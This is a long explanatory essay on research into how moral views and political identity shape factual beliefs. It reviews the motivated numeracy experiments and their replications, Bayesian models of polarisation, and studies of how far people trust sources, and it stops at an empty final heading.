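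This reply is weaker when comparing two parents who both left on purpose. People might reasonably suspect that a parent who leaves a child to meet a lover is careless in other ways too, and has taken fewer precautions than one who goes to work. That suspicion could explain part of the difference between those ratings.

Participants may instead have used the danger scale to express disapproval because they had no other way to do so. Thomas and colleagues tested this by asking some participants whether the parent had done something wrong. They expected the question to weaken the effect, but it made the effect stronger, according to UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016). Thinking explicitly about the parent's conduct seems to have brought estimates of danger further in line with the moral judgement.

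Moral disapproval also affects beliefs about what caused an event. In a 1992 experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, people read about a young man who had a traffic accident while hurrying home to hide something from his parents. They considered him more responsible for causing the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if it was an anniversary present. As in the parenting studies, the motive changed while the physical events stayed the same.

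### Interrogation

Research on torture provides weaker evidence. In *Tortured beliefs*, Ames and Lee (2015) asked Americans to read about a foiled al-Qaeda attack. Interrogators had obtained some of the information by coercion and some without it. According to PR Newswire's *American torture supporters are often biased to believe torture works*, people who already supported torture were twice as likely as opponents to rate the coerced information as more important.

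Everyone read about the same attack, so differences in the evidence cannot explain the result. But Ames and Lee measured people's support for torture and did not try to change it. Some participants may have supported torture because they already believed it worked, and that belief could have led them to see the coerced information as more valuable.

In *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action*, Houck, McFarland and colleagues argue that beliefs about the effectiveness of torture influence support for it. When people explained their opinions, they relied more on whether torture works than on whether it is inherently wrong. We would expect this if factual beliefs shape moral verdicts, but moral coherence predicts it too, because people who adjust their factual beliefs to suit a verdict will sincerely cite those beliefs in its defence. We therefore cannot tell from such explanations whether the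 belief or the verdict came first.

Moral views about torture can also change without a matching change in beliefs about its effectiveness. National Affairs' *Brutal truth* describes surveys in which support for torture fell, by 14% in one and 30% in another, when people learned that it often takes weeks or months to produce results. Respondents objected to prolonged torture because they found it cruel, not because they had decided it was ineffective. If that description is right, at least some people can reject a practice on moral grounds without convincing themselves that it is useless.

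### Asking about values first

Barron and colleagues tested whether values affect factual beliefs, without giving people any argument or story. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of an online experiment, two of which provide the main test. In one, 385 people said how far they agreed with six moral statements, such as "It is wrong to eat animals", and then rated how likely six related factual statements were to be true, such as "Animals feel less pain than humans". In the other, 375 people rated only the factual statements. The researchers chose factual questions without a clear scientific consensus because they expected people to bend their beliefs about these more easily.

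Thinking about values hardly changed the overall distribution of beliefs. But when the researchers separated participants by their politics, they found that the left and the right had moved in opposite directions. The table shows average beliefs on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score means more belief in facts that support values typical of the left. The averages follow from the regression that Barron and colleagues published:

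| Participants | Values not asked | Values asked first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the sample average | 3.594 | 3.669 | +0.075 |
| Right of the sample average | 3.325 | 3.201 | −0.124 |
| Gap between them | 0.269 | 0.468 | +0.199 |

A fifth of a point is a small change on a five-point scale, but it increased the gap between left and right by about three-quarters. The increase was larger when the researchers compared Democrats with Republicans (0.294) or Clinton voters with Trump voters (0.315). The wider gap as a whole is unlikely to be due to chance, but judging by the published standard errors, the left's shift alone could be.

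These figures measure only the extra effect of bringing values to mind. People in the comparison group also had values, and may already have fitted their beliefs to those values before the experiment began. The total influence of values could therefore be much larger than 0.199 points. We can't determine how much larger from this experiment, because the original gap of 0.269 may also come from differences in news sources, experiences or knowledge.

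One reason for caution is that Barron and colleagues had not specified this regression in the plan they registered before the experiment. They also expected a larger effect on issues where people's values differed more, but did not find one. Participants who had just stated their values may have tried to make their factual answers look consistent with those values, or may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Barron and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern but cannot rule it out.

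The result fits identity-protective cognition as well as it fits moral coherence. The comparison group never stated its values, so the researchers could only sort people by their politics. A question about whether abortion should be legal may make people think about right and wrong, but it may also remind them which political side they are on. Barron and colleagues favour the explanation that people conform to their own side. To separate the two, researchers could measure everyone's values some weeks before the experiment and then look at people who disagree with their own party. If moral coherence is at work, thinking about their values should move those people towards them, even when this takes them away from their party.

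The chance to keep money had no such effect. At the end of the experiment, participants could divide $3 between themselves and a charity related to each issue. Most did not know about this in advance, but 377 saw the donation decision on the same page as the questions about values and beliefs. They could have justified keeping the money by deciding, for example, that animals feel little pain. On average, their beliefs, values and donations were about the same as those of the other participants.

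This suggests that values influence beliefs more readily than money does, but $3 is a small incentive. Many participants gave less than a dollar and may not have felt they needed an excuse. Some people may also have adjusted their beliefs to justify keeping the money and others to justify giving it away, which would leave the average unchanged. Another 363 people knew that a stranger would see their answers before deciding whether to donate, and the political gap in their beliefs was no wider either.

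### Beliefs before and after a moral choice

These experiments all treat the moral judgement as a cause and the factual belief as an effect. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, studied how both develop while people make up their minds. Their participants, 251 people in Britain and 600 students in Melbourne, imagined leading a developing country that had to approve or reject a coal mine. Two advisers, one arguing for the mine and one against it, disagreed about facts, such as how many jobs it would create, and about values, such as whether the environment or human welfare should come first.

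The British participants rated their agreement with 14 of the advisers' claims before they knew about the decision, and again after they had made it. The first time, the researchers mixed in 16 irrelevant claims to hide any connection between the 14. They averaged each person's ratings into a score for how far their beliefs favoured the mine. People who later approved the mine and people who later rejected it began with fairly similar scores but ended much further apart. Each group had moved towards beliefs that supported its own choice, although everyone had read both sides of the argument.

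To test whether people were adjusting their beliefs to justify a decision they had already announced, the researchers divided the Melbourne students into four groups of about 150. One group repeated the original procedure. A second group read the dilemma but rated the claims again before reporting a decision, and their beliefs still diverged. A third group read about the same country and its problems without having to weigh one concern against another, and a fourth read about the history of pasta. In these last two groups, the beliefs of people who would later approve the mine did not diverge from those of people who would later reject it.

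So beliefs began to change before anyone reported a verdict, apparently because people had to resolve a conflict. However, people in the second group may have privately decided while reading. Ordinary persuasion could also explain some of the change. A student who found the second adviser's claim about jobs convincing might have lowered her estimate and rejected the mine for that reason. The researchers assigned students to groups at random, but the students chose whether to approve the mine, so comparing those who approved it with those who rejected it cannot show whether the moral view or the factual belief changed first. The single score also combines factual claims with moral ones, so it does not show how far the purely factual beliefs shifted.

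Runagall-McNaull and colleagues also measured how well each person's beliefs fitted together. For every pair of claims on the same side of the argument, they subtracted the difference between the person's two ratings from one, so similar ratings scored higher. People whose beliefs fitted together well at the start found the decision easier, and those whose final beliefs gave more support to their choice were more confident in it. *Causal coherence*, a longer account of the same studies, adds that the connections between beliefs became stronger as people reached a judgement.

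This may help explain why people can feel sure about disputed facts. If they have adjusted their beliefs to support a decision, those beliefs will then seem to confirm that it was right. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements but no more accurate. Their confidence was an especially poor guide to accuracy when the facts conflicted with a strongly held moral belief.

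### Do people think moral reasons should shape beliefs?

Psychologists usually treat the influence of morality on factual belief as an error that people would want to avoid if they noticed it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, asked whether people see it that way. In three studies, participants read about everyday situations in which the evidence supported one belief and a moral obligation favoured another. For example, someone might have evidence that a friend committed a crime, but also a duty of loyalty to believe the friend is innocent. Participants then judged what the person in the story ought to believe.

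Cusimano and Lombrozo found that many participants thought moral considerations could justify a belief that an impartial look at the evidence would not support. Participants demanded less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one. They also sometimes treated a belief's moral value as a reason in itself to hold it, even when they recognised that the evidence for it was poor.

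Demanding more evidence for some beliefs than for others can be defended. Wrongly concluding that a friend is a criminal may do more harm than wrongly trusting them, so it makes sense to be careful before reaching that conclusion. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a similar reason. But requiring more proof before a jury convicts does not make the defendant any less likely to be guilty. Philosophers disagree about whether moral stakes can properly affect what someone believes, or only what they do.

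These findings complicate Kunda's account, in which people who reason towards a desired conclusion keep an illusion of objectivity. Some people may not be trying to be objective. A person who thinks loyalty requires believing in a friend's innocence might admit to giving the friend special treatment and see nothing wrong with it. It is less clear that people would say the same about their beliefs on deterrence or the effects of immigration. Cusimano and Lombrozo's stories are about what we owe to people we know, and someone who accepts partiality towards a friend may still think voters should judge a policy by the evidence.

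## Are better reasoners more divided over contested facts?

Motivated numeracy is the claim that numerate people use their skill selectively, and so are more divided over contested facts than less numerate people. The 2012 climate survey gave some sign of this, but its correlations were tiny and could not show that numeracy widened the gap. Kahan and colleagues then ran a very influential experiment, first circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote the journalist Ezra Klein's summary, "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them," in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024).

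### Two explanations and their predictions

Kahan and colleagues designed the experiment to test the same two explanations as the climate survey. One, which they call the "science comprehension thesis", is Sunstein's view that the public is divided because people reason poorly. The other is identity-protective cognition.

Both explanations imply that more numerate people will do better on a numerical problem about something uncontroversial. On a political problem, the gap between how liberals and conservatives read the same data should shrink as numeracy rises if poor reasoning causes the division, but grow if people use their reasoning skill to defend their side's position.

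### The table

Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. They saw only the four counts in the first two columns of the table; the last two columns show the calculation.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
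|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Neither of the two simplest comparisons shows that the cream works. Among its users, 223 got better and 75 got worse, but rashes often clear up without treatment. More users than non-users got better (223 against 107), but more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it.

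The correct method is to divide the number who got better in each row by that row's total. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 (83.6%) of the 128 who did not use it. Users were therefore about nine percentage points less likely to recover. Most people take one of the two shortcuts, and Kahan and colleagues deliberately chose numbers for which both give the wrong answer.

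Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer. Now 75 of the 298 users got better (25.2%), compared with 21 of the 128 non-users (16.4%), so the cream helps. Both shortcuts lead to the wrong conclusion that it does harm.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on gun control. The rows showed cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen over the next year. The researchers again swapped the headings to make two versions, one favouring gun control and one counting against it. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four tables.

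The arithmetic is identical in all four versions of the problem. If liberals and conservatives do equally well with the skin cream but not with gun control, a difference in mathematical ability can't explain the gap on gun control. Participants also only had to judge what the data showed. They could accept that crime fell more often in the cities with bans and still doubt that the bans were responsible.

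### The original results

Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults recruited by the polling firm YouGov in spring 2013. The participants answered nine numeracy questions and got 3.7 right on average. The researchers combined each participant's party and ideology into a single left-right score.

59% of participants answered the problem incorrectly, which is worse than guessing. When the problem was about a skin cream, politics made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but numeracy made a large one. About 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When the problem was about gun control, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did.

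The researchers used a statistical model to compare typical liberal Democrats with typical conservative Republicans. Among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun control table correctly than those on the other side. Among people who had answered seven correctly, the difference was 45 points.

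The model also gives the benefit of being numerate in each situation. These figures show how many percentage points more likely someone with seven correct answers was to read the gun control table correctly than someone with three:

| | Data favoured their side | Data went against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | +32 | +11 |
| Conservative Republican | +21 | +3 |

Numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer was welcome. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that make people misread the data at first glance. When the data show that the ban reduced crime, a quick reading suggests that it increased crime. Liberals find this unwelcome and look again, and the numerate ones work out the correct answer. When the data show that the ban increased crime, a quick reading suggests that it reduced crime, so even numerate liberals are satisfied and stop there.

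They also argue that people did not simply pick their side's answer without looking at the numbers. If they had, less numerate people would have done as well as numerate ones whenever the right answer supported their side.

The evidence was weaker than the study's fame suggests. The 20-point increase, from 25 to 45, had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true increase could have been as small as 4. The labels "low" and "high" numeracy are also a little misleading, because a "low" scorer with three correct answers was close to average, while a "high" scorer with seven was in about the top tenth.

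Kahan and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that a person of average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime. They suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected the ban not to work. If so, people's existing beliefs about guns affected their answers in a way that party loyalty does not explain.

### The replication record

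Later attempts to repeat the finding have mostly failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success came from Australia, where 504 people interpreted data about climate change.

The failures usually concern only the role of numeracy. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), for example, Ballarini and Sloman found that people generally tended to read political data in line with their views, but this tendency was no stronger among numerate people. Persson and colleagues reported one of the mixed results in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Among about 3,000 participants, they did not find the general interaction between politics and numeracy that the theory predicts.

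In 2020, Connor and colleagues gave a more favourable count of four successful replications, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 participants. The counts may differ partly because researchers use the term "motivated numeracy" loosely. Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect" in their own European sample, but they reproduced the general partisan bias, and their more numerate participants were no more divided than the rest.

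Even that bias does not appear on every contested topic. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,500 Americans fictional data about COVID-19 topics including lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had endorsed as a treatment. Republicans and Democrats interpreted the data about equally well whichever side it favoured, and numeracy did not change this.

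However, numerate participants in that study read the COVID-19 tables no better than less numerate ones, so they were probably not doing the calculation. The study is therefore a poor test of whether people calculate selectively. Many participants seem to have relied on what they already believed. One table compared COVID-19 with seasonal flu, and 86% of those who saw it said that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, whichever way round the researchers had put the headings.

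Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, studied the original topics again with 1,000 Americans. Numeracy did not increase the political divide in the way the theory predicts. But participants' politics correlated only weakly (0.24) with their views on whether gun control reduces crime, so politics was only a rough guide to which answer each person would welcome.

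Yu and Opfer therefore also sorted participants by what they had said about the effects of gun control before seeing the data. In this analysis, numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their earlier opinion. The same was true of the skin cream, on which neither party has a position. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, some numerate people read data selectively to suit their opinion on the question rather than their political identity.

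In 2017, Kahan and Peters replied to the early failures, arguing that other researchers had used small convenience samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. Their argument has some merit, because showing that numeracy changes the size of a bias takes far more participants than showing that the bias exists, and highly numerate partisans are scarce. But it does not explain why several of these samples showed the partisan bias without the effect of numeracy. If the volunteers had been too unusual to respond to politics, both should have disappeared.

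### A test with a representative sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a probability panel whose organisers select people at random from the population instead of relying on volunteers. They had consulted one of the original authors to make sure the panel was representative enough. Their sample was about twice the size of the original.

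Participants answered questions on one of five topics, chosen at random: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They gave their position on the topic and then took a nine-question numeracy test. Finally, they read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a relevant policy with cities that had not, and interpreted a table containing the same four numbers as in the original experiment.

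People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result was congenial, meaning that it supported their political side. More numerate people also did better overall, but numeracy helped them just as much with uncongenial results as with congenial ones (the estimated effects were 0.110 and 0.111). The interaction between numeracy and congeniality, which is the test of motivated numeracy, was practically zero (0.002). Stagnaro and colleagues also found no interaction when they analyzed liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

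The gun control results pointed in the opposite direction to the original finding. The less numerate half of participants were 19 points more accurate when the result was congenial, compared with only 2 points for the more numerate half. This contrast could be due to chance, and only about a fifth of the sample saw the gun control table, so it is not good evidence that numeracy removes the bias. But the contrast does make it hard to argue that the original claim is true of guns and fails only on other topics. Only the taxation results resembled the original, and that interaction was not statistically significant either.

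The partisan bias fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points when the researchers accounted for participants' prior beliefs about the policy's effects.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports three studies in which 2,799 participants interpreted data about gun control. People again reached the correct conclusion more often when it suited their politics. Numerate people and those who tried harder were more accurate in general, but the size of the bias was unrelated to numeracy or effort.

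McKenna and Dunning then looked at the reasons behind the answers. When the correct conclusion was welcome, people reached it more often, but they were no better at finding a valid statistical argument for it. In the version of the original table where the ban reduces crime, for example, crime fell in 75 cities with a ban and in only 21 without one. Someone who wants the ban to work can get the right answer by comparing those two numbers, although the comparison is invalid because it ignores how many cities were in each group. Finding a convenient pair of numbers takes no special skill, so numerate people are no better at it.

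McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization". Kahan's explanation is different: numerate people are more often right when the correct answer is welcome because they go back and calculate properly. If that were the main cause of the bias, the extra correct answers should have come with valid reasons.

McKenna and Dunning found that the bias was not due to people having to guess. In their last study, the reasons people gave had some influence across several problems, which suggests that people did not completely ignore the data in favor of their side's position. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

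Presenting the data differently may work better than training. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, each with about 1,000 people. The political problem was whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers measured ideology with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes to authority, tradition and social order. Each participant solved their problem once without help and once with it.

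In the first experiment, the help was a written explanation of the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers added percentages to the table beside the counts. Without them, 64% of the most authoritarian participants answered correctly when the data showed that generous rules increased extremism, but only 31% did when the data showed the reverse. With the percentages, 64% and 62% answered correctly. The least authoritarian participants also became more accurate, but their accuracy gap between welcome and unwelcome results narrowed less, from 19 points to 13.

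These figures come from small groups, since only 171 people in the main analysis saw the prayer room problem. No comparison group solved the problem twice without help, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, the result fits Kunda's view that people accept unwelcome conclusions when they cannot build a plausible case against them. Building such a case is much harder when the table includes percentages than when it shows only raw counts.

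Gustafsson and colleagues found no sign that numeracy increased the ideological bias, but a political topic seemed to make numerate people less accurate. In the second experiment, 85% of the most numerate participants solved the skin cream problem correctly, compared with 75% for the prayer room problem. The least numerate did about equally badly on both. The original study showed a similar drop. People who are good with numbers may calculate less often when they already have opinions about a topic, without showing more ideological bias than less numerate people.

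Yu and Opfer also tried a simpler format, drawing each row of the table as a line divided in proportion to its two counts. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The lines helped just as much with the skin cream as with gun control, so they seem to make proportions easier to see rather than counteract political bias specifically.

### Reflection and self-control

All of these experiments use similar tables, and numeracy is only one reasoning skill. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) studied two others: cognitive reflection (the tendency to question an answer that seems intuitively right) and inhibitory control (the ability to suppress an automatic response). They collected 4,963 ratings of news messages on political and non-political topics from 504 people in the United Kingdom.

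People favoured messages that suited their ideology. Neither reflectiveness nor inhibitory control seemed to affect this bias much, but on political topics more reflective people were more likely to show less bias than more. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

Borghi and colleagues' result conflicts with a 2013 study by Kahan, in which people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were more selective about which evidence they credited. The result is only modest evidence in favour of reflection, since they judge the association to be small. But it suggests that the failure to find more bias among better reasoners is not limited to the skin cream and gun control tables.

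### Motivated to reason, or motivated reasoning?

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that the original result would not have supported identity-protective cognition even if other researchers had replicated it. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of information to some goal other than the truth. Someone who reasons this way underweights evidence because it is unwelcome, or overweights it because it is welcome. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre find no such distortion in Kahan's own explanation of the numeracy effect.

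A numerate liberal might see a table that seems to show that a gun ban increased crime. The liberal dislikes this result, does the calculation and discovers that the ban reduced crime. The liberal has weighed the evidence correctly, because the wish for a particular answer prompted the calculation but did not distort it. Numerate people do the same calculation for the skin cream.

Suppose a numerate liberal sees a table that seems to show the ban reducing crime and accepts this without checking. The answer is wrong, but the liberal reached it through an ordinary shortcut that people also use when the data are about skin cream, rather than by working out what the data showed and then discounting it.

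Kahan's explanation also doesn't account for the many numerate people who do the calculation when the topic is a skin cream. He says that people stop at the shortcut because the apparent result doesn't threaten them, but a result about a skin cream doesn't threaten them either. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may avoid calculating on political topics because they are afraid of what they will find. They say this would still be a motive for not reasoning, as when someone chooses not to read a newspaper that might contain bad news.

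Their conclusion requires only that Kahan's explanation might be correct. In that case, the numeracy effect could arise without motivated reasoning in his sense, so finding the effect would not show that such reasoning occurred.

The argument works against Kahan's definition, but it is less convincing against a broader one. Over a year, a shopper who adds up the bill again only when the total seems too high will catch most of the overcharges and few of the undercharges. The wish to pay less has affected what the shopper believes, even though every sum is correct. If motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, then stopping the check when one likes the answer seems to qualify. Kunda's account, in which people search selectively for support, is closer to this broader definition.

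### What survives

Most of the replications, including the one with a large representative sample, found that people read data in favour of their own side, although not for COVID-19. The further claim that numerate people do this more than others has not held up, as the best estimate of the extra bias is close to zero.

Stagnaro and colleagues did not find that numerate people were less biased either, so their results do not support the view that poor reasoning causes the division. Teaching people to handle numbers would probably make both sides more accurate but leave the gap between them about as wide. The experiments also do not explain why the most scientifically literate Americans were slightly further apart on climate change in the 2012 survey. They measure how people read a table they have just been given, whereas opinions on climate change reflect years of choosing what to read and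 whom to trust.

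## Are partisan factual beliefs biased, reasonable or insincere?

Most replications of Kahan's gun control experiment found that people read data in favour of their own side, but the results don't show why. People may want a particular answer and reason their way towards it. They may have no such wish, but hold different prior beliefs and trust different sources, so that the same report reasonably affects them differently. Or they may give an answer they don't believe because it makes their side look good, which researchers call expressive responding. Any of these could produce the same gap between Democrats and Republicans in a survey.

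### How reasonable people can move apart

Suppose Ann thinks it is 80% likely that a certain gun law saves lives, and Bob thinks it is 20% likely. A new study reports that the law saves lives. Ann and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case its result is correct, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its result is no better than a coin toss.

If the law saves lives, the probability of this report is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it doesn't, only a worthless study could have produced the report, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The report is therefore three times as probable if the law saves lives as if it doesn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.

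Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs using evidence, Ann and Bob should each multiply their odds by this ratio. Ann's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%. Bob's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%, so they now disagree less about the law.

However, they now disagree more about whether the study is sound. By the same rule, Ann should now think the study is 62% likely to be sound, and Bob only 29%, because a result that surprises him is more likely to come from a bad study. This may also be why the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment gave a lower rating to the study that contradicted their views.

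Now suppose Bob thinks the researchers are campaigners who would have reported that the law saves lives whatever they found. For him the likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 20%, and the gap between him and Ann grows:

| | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| After, if both think the study may be sound | 92% | 43% | 49 points |
| After, if Bob thinks the result was fixed in advance | 92% | 20% | 72 points |

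Bob may be wrong about the researchers, but he has drawn the right conclusion from what he believes about them. He could reach it without wanting the law to fail.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that a confound undermines the two most common experiments on such reasoning. In one, researchers describe the same method to everyone but vary whether its result suits the participant's politics. In the other, they present the same information but vary which party endorses it. Both designs are supposed to change only whether people welcome the information, but they also change how plausible it is given a person's prior beliefs, or how far that person trusts its source.

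Kahan's 2013 experiment on cognitive reflection is an example of the first design. Participants took a short reasoning test that he described as a measure of open-mindedness. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics score higher. People on the left considered the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. But someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming will expect open-minded people to accept it, and so has a reason to doubt any test of open-mindedness that favours sceptics.

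The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued in 2019 that we can't infer a person's motive from the fact that they dismiss a report on global warming. The person may be protecting a cherished conclusion, or may be trying to get the facts right but doubt the scientists who wrote the report.

### Whom to trust

The philosopher Neil Levy defends ordinary believers more broadly in *Bad Beliefs* (2021). Almost nobody can check climate science or the safety of a vaccine for themselves, so people have to decide whom to believe by looking for signs of competence, such as qualifications and agreement among experts, and signs of goodwill. Levy calls these signs higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable other evidence is. Shared values are a reasonable sign of goodwill, because someone who cares about the same things as you has less reason to mislead you.

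On Levy's account, false beliefs spread because the information environment is polluted. Companies and campaigners fund experts who only look independent, and politicians attack the credibility of real ones. A conservative who follows conservative commentators on the climate is then using the same method as a liberal who follows liberal ones, and one of them happens to end up with false beliefs.

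This explains a lot of disagreement without any motivated reasoning, but people seem to rely on shared politics even when it doesn't indicate competence. In a 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, participants sorted coloured shapes into invented categories and could ask other people for help. They had seen how well each of these people did at the task and knew some of their political opinions. They tended to choose advisers who agreed with them politically, even when others were better at sorting shapes. Levy could reply that a generally sensible habit failed in an artificial task, but the participants had direct evidence of who was competent and gave it too little weight.

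Evidence about party endorsements fits Levy's account better. If voters follow their party because they know little else about a policy, they should follow it less when they learn more. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party endorsements, but thinking harder alone did not.

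### Can polarisation be both predictable and rational?

Before the study came out, Ann should have expected a 65% chance that it would raise her confidence to 92% and a 35% chance that it would lower it to 57%. These average out to about 80%, where she started, so she had no reason to expect the study to move her either way on average. Under standard Bayesian reasoning, anyone who expects future evidence to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident.

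Yet people can often predict how their politics will change. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst recalls leaving for a liberal university in a city while his old friend Dan worked as a bartender in a rural town. Neither had a firm view on whether guns make people safer, but both could have guessed what each would think five years later. In a 2018 poll that Dorst cites, 89% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats believed that guns increase safety. On the standard account, either Dorst and Dan should have changed their minds at once, or their later beliefs were irrational.

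Dorst argues that predictable changes in belief can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person should be unsure how to respond to it. In his example, Haley knows that somebody has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, she sees a string of letters that can be completed to make a word, as P-AN-T can become "planet", and if it landed tails, she sees a string that can't. When Haley finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads, but when she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed it.

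In Dorst's model, there is no word half the time, Haley finds a word a quarter of the time, and she misses one a quarter of the time. A standard Bayesian in her position would be certain that there is a word after finding one, and one-third confident after finding nothing. The Bayesian's average confidence would be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 50%, the same as at the start.

But strings that contain a word may look slightly more like words, and Haley may pick up on this without being sure that she has. Dorst supposes that she is two-thirds confident of heads when she has missed a word and one-third confident when there is none. Her average confidence in heads is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 58%. She is at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian in every case, yet she could have predicted that her confidence would rise on average.

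Thomas, who sees a completable string only when the coin lands tails, will tend to move the other way. Dorst tested this with real word puzzles. After four puzzles, people in Haley's position were on average 57.7% confident of heads, and people in Thomas's position 36.3%. Participants who saw coloured marbles instead, a kind of evidence that is clear how to respond to, moved apart much less.

Dorst thinks that his university made him better at recognising evidence against the claim that guns increase safety, and that Dan's town made Dan better at recognising evidence for it. They might agree about a particular school shooting or act of self-defence. But their general opinions rest on hundreds of such cases that they have mostly forgotten, so they can't settle the disagreement by comparing their evidence.

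Critics doubt that this is rational. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule with an example about betting. If you expect a contract to be worth less to you in a moment, on average, you should be willing to sell it now for slightly less than its current value. Dorst answers that Haley would not lose money by letting her later self decide, because each puzzle can be expected to make her more accurate. However, this holds only for one puzzle at a time. To show that a long series could make her confident that most of the coins landed heads, Dorst has to assume that she forgets the letters after each puzzle and that this is not irrational. His experiment shows that ambiguous evidence divides people, but not that they respond to it as well as they could.

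### Testing for a motive

To find out whether people are biased, researchers need to know how an unbiased person would respond. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) established this in *Bayesian or biased?* by controlling how reliable the evidence was. They asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true, for example that wages had risen in Barack Obama's final four years as president. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times out of three. Later they judged every statement again.

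The researchers could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should believe. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%, so moving to 80% was five points too far. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection came closer to the correct figure. High scorers responded more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than low scorers did, but mostly because low scorers moved too far when a signal was unwelcome and not far enough when it was welcome, which is the opposite of political bias.

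Tappin and colleagues measured beliefs because people's ratings of evidence can be misleading. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, women who drank a lot of coffee doubted the article but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. If Kunda had asked only about the article, she might have concluded that they had ignored it.

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, instead used messages that should not affect an unbiased person's trust in their source. Participants first estimated a number on a politically charged topic, such as crime, immigration or climate change, choosing a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their estimate. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and participants judged how likely it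 was that the source was truthful.

Suppose the message is "higher". The truthful source sends this message if the answer is above the person's estimate, and the lying source sends it if the answer is below. The person considers these equally likely, so the message is equally likely to have come from either source. A Bayesian should therefore put the chance that the source is truthful at 50%, whatever their politics and however extreme their estimate. In Ann and Bob's case, prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the study. Thaler's design removes this effect, and because the sources are anonymous, nobody can have distrusted them beforehand.

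Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* found that people judged a source about 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful when its message favoured their own side. This happened on eight of the nine topics, and Thaler confirmed it in a second, preregistered experiment. These results are the best evidence that people's wishes affect how they judge political information. The effect is about as large as the bias Stagnaro and colleagues found with their policy tables.

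The argument depends on people reporting the true middle of their beliefs, and even slight hedging could matter. A liberal who gives a moderate-sounding figure but suspects that the answer is more favourable to liberals would have good reason to trust a message that says so. If people on both sides thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer favoured their side more than the figure they gave, perfect Bayesians would produce the whole 9-point difference. Thaler paid participants for accuracy, which gave them a reason not to hedge, but they may not have been able to identify the middle of their beliefs so precisely.

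### Does the order of information matter?

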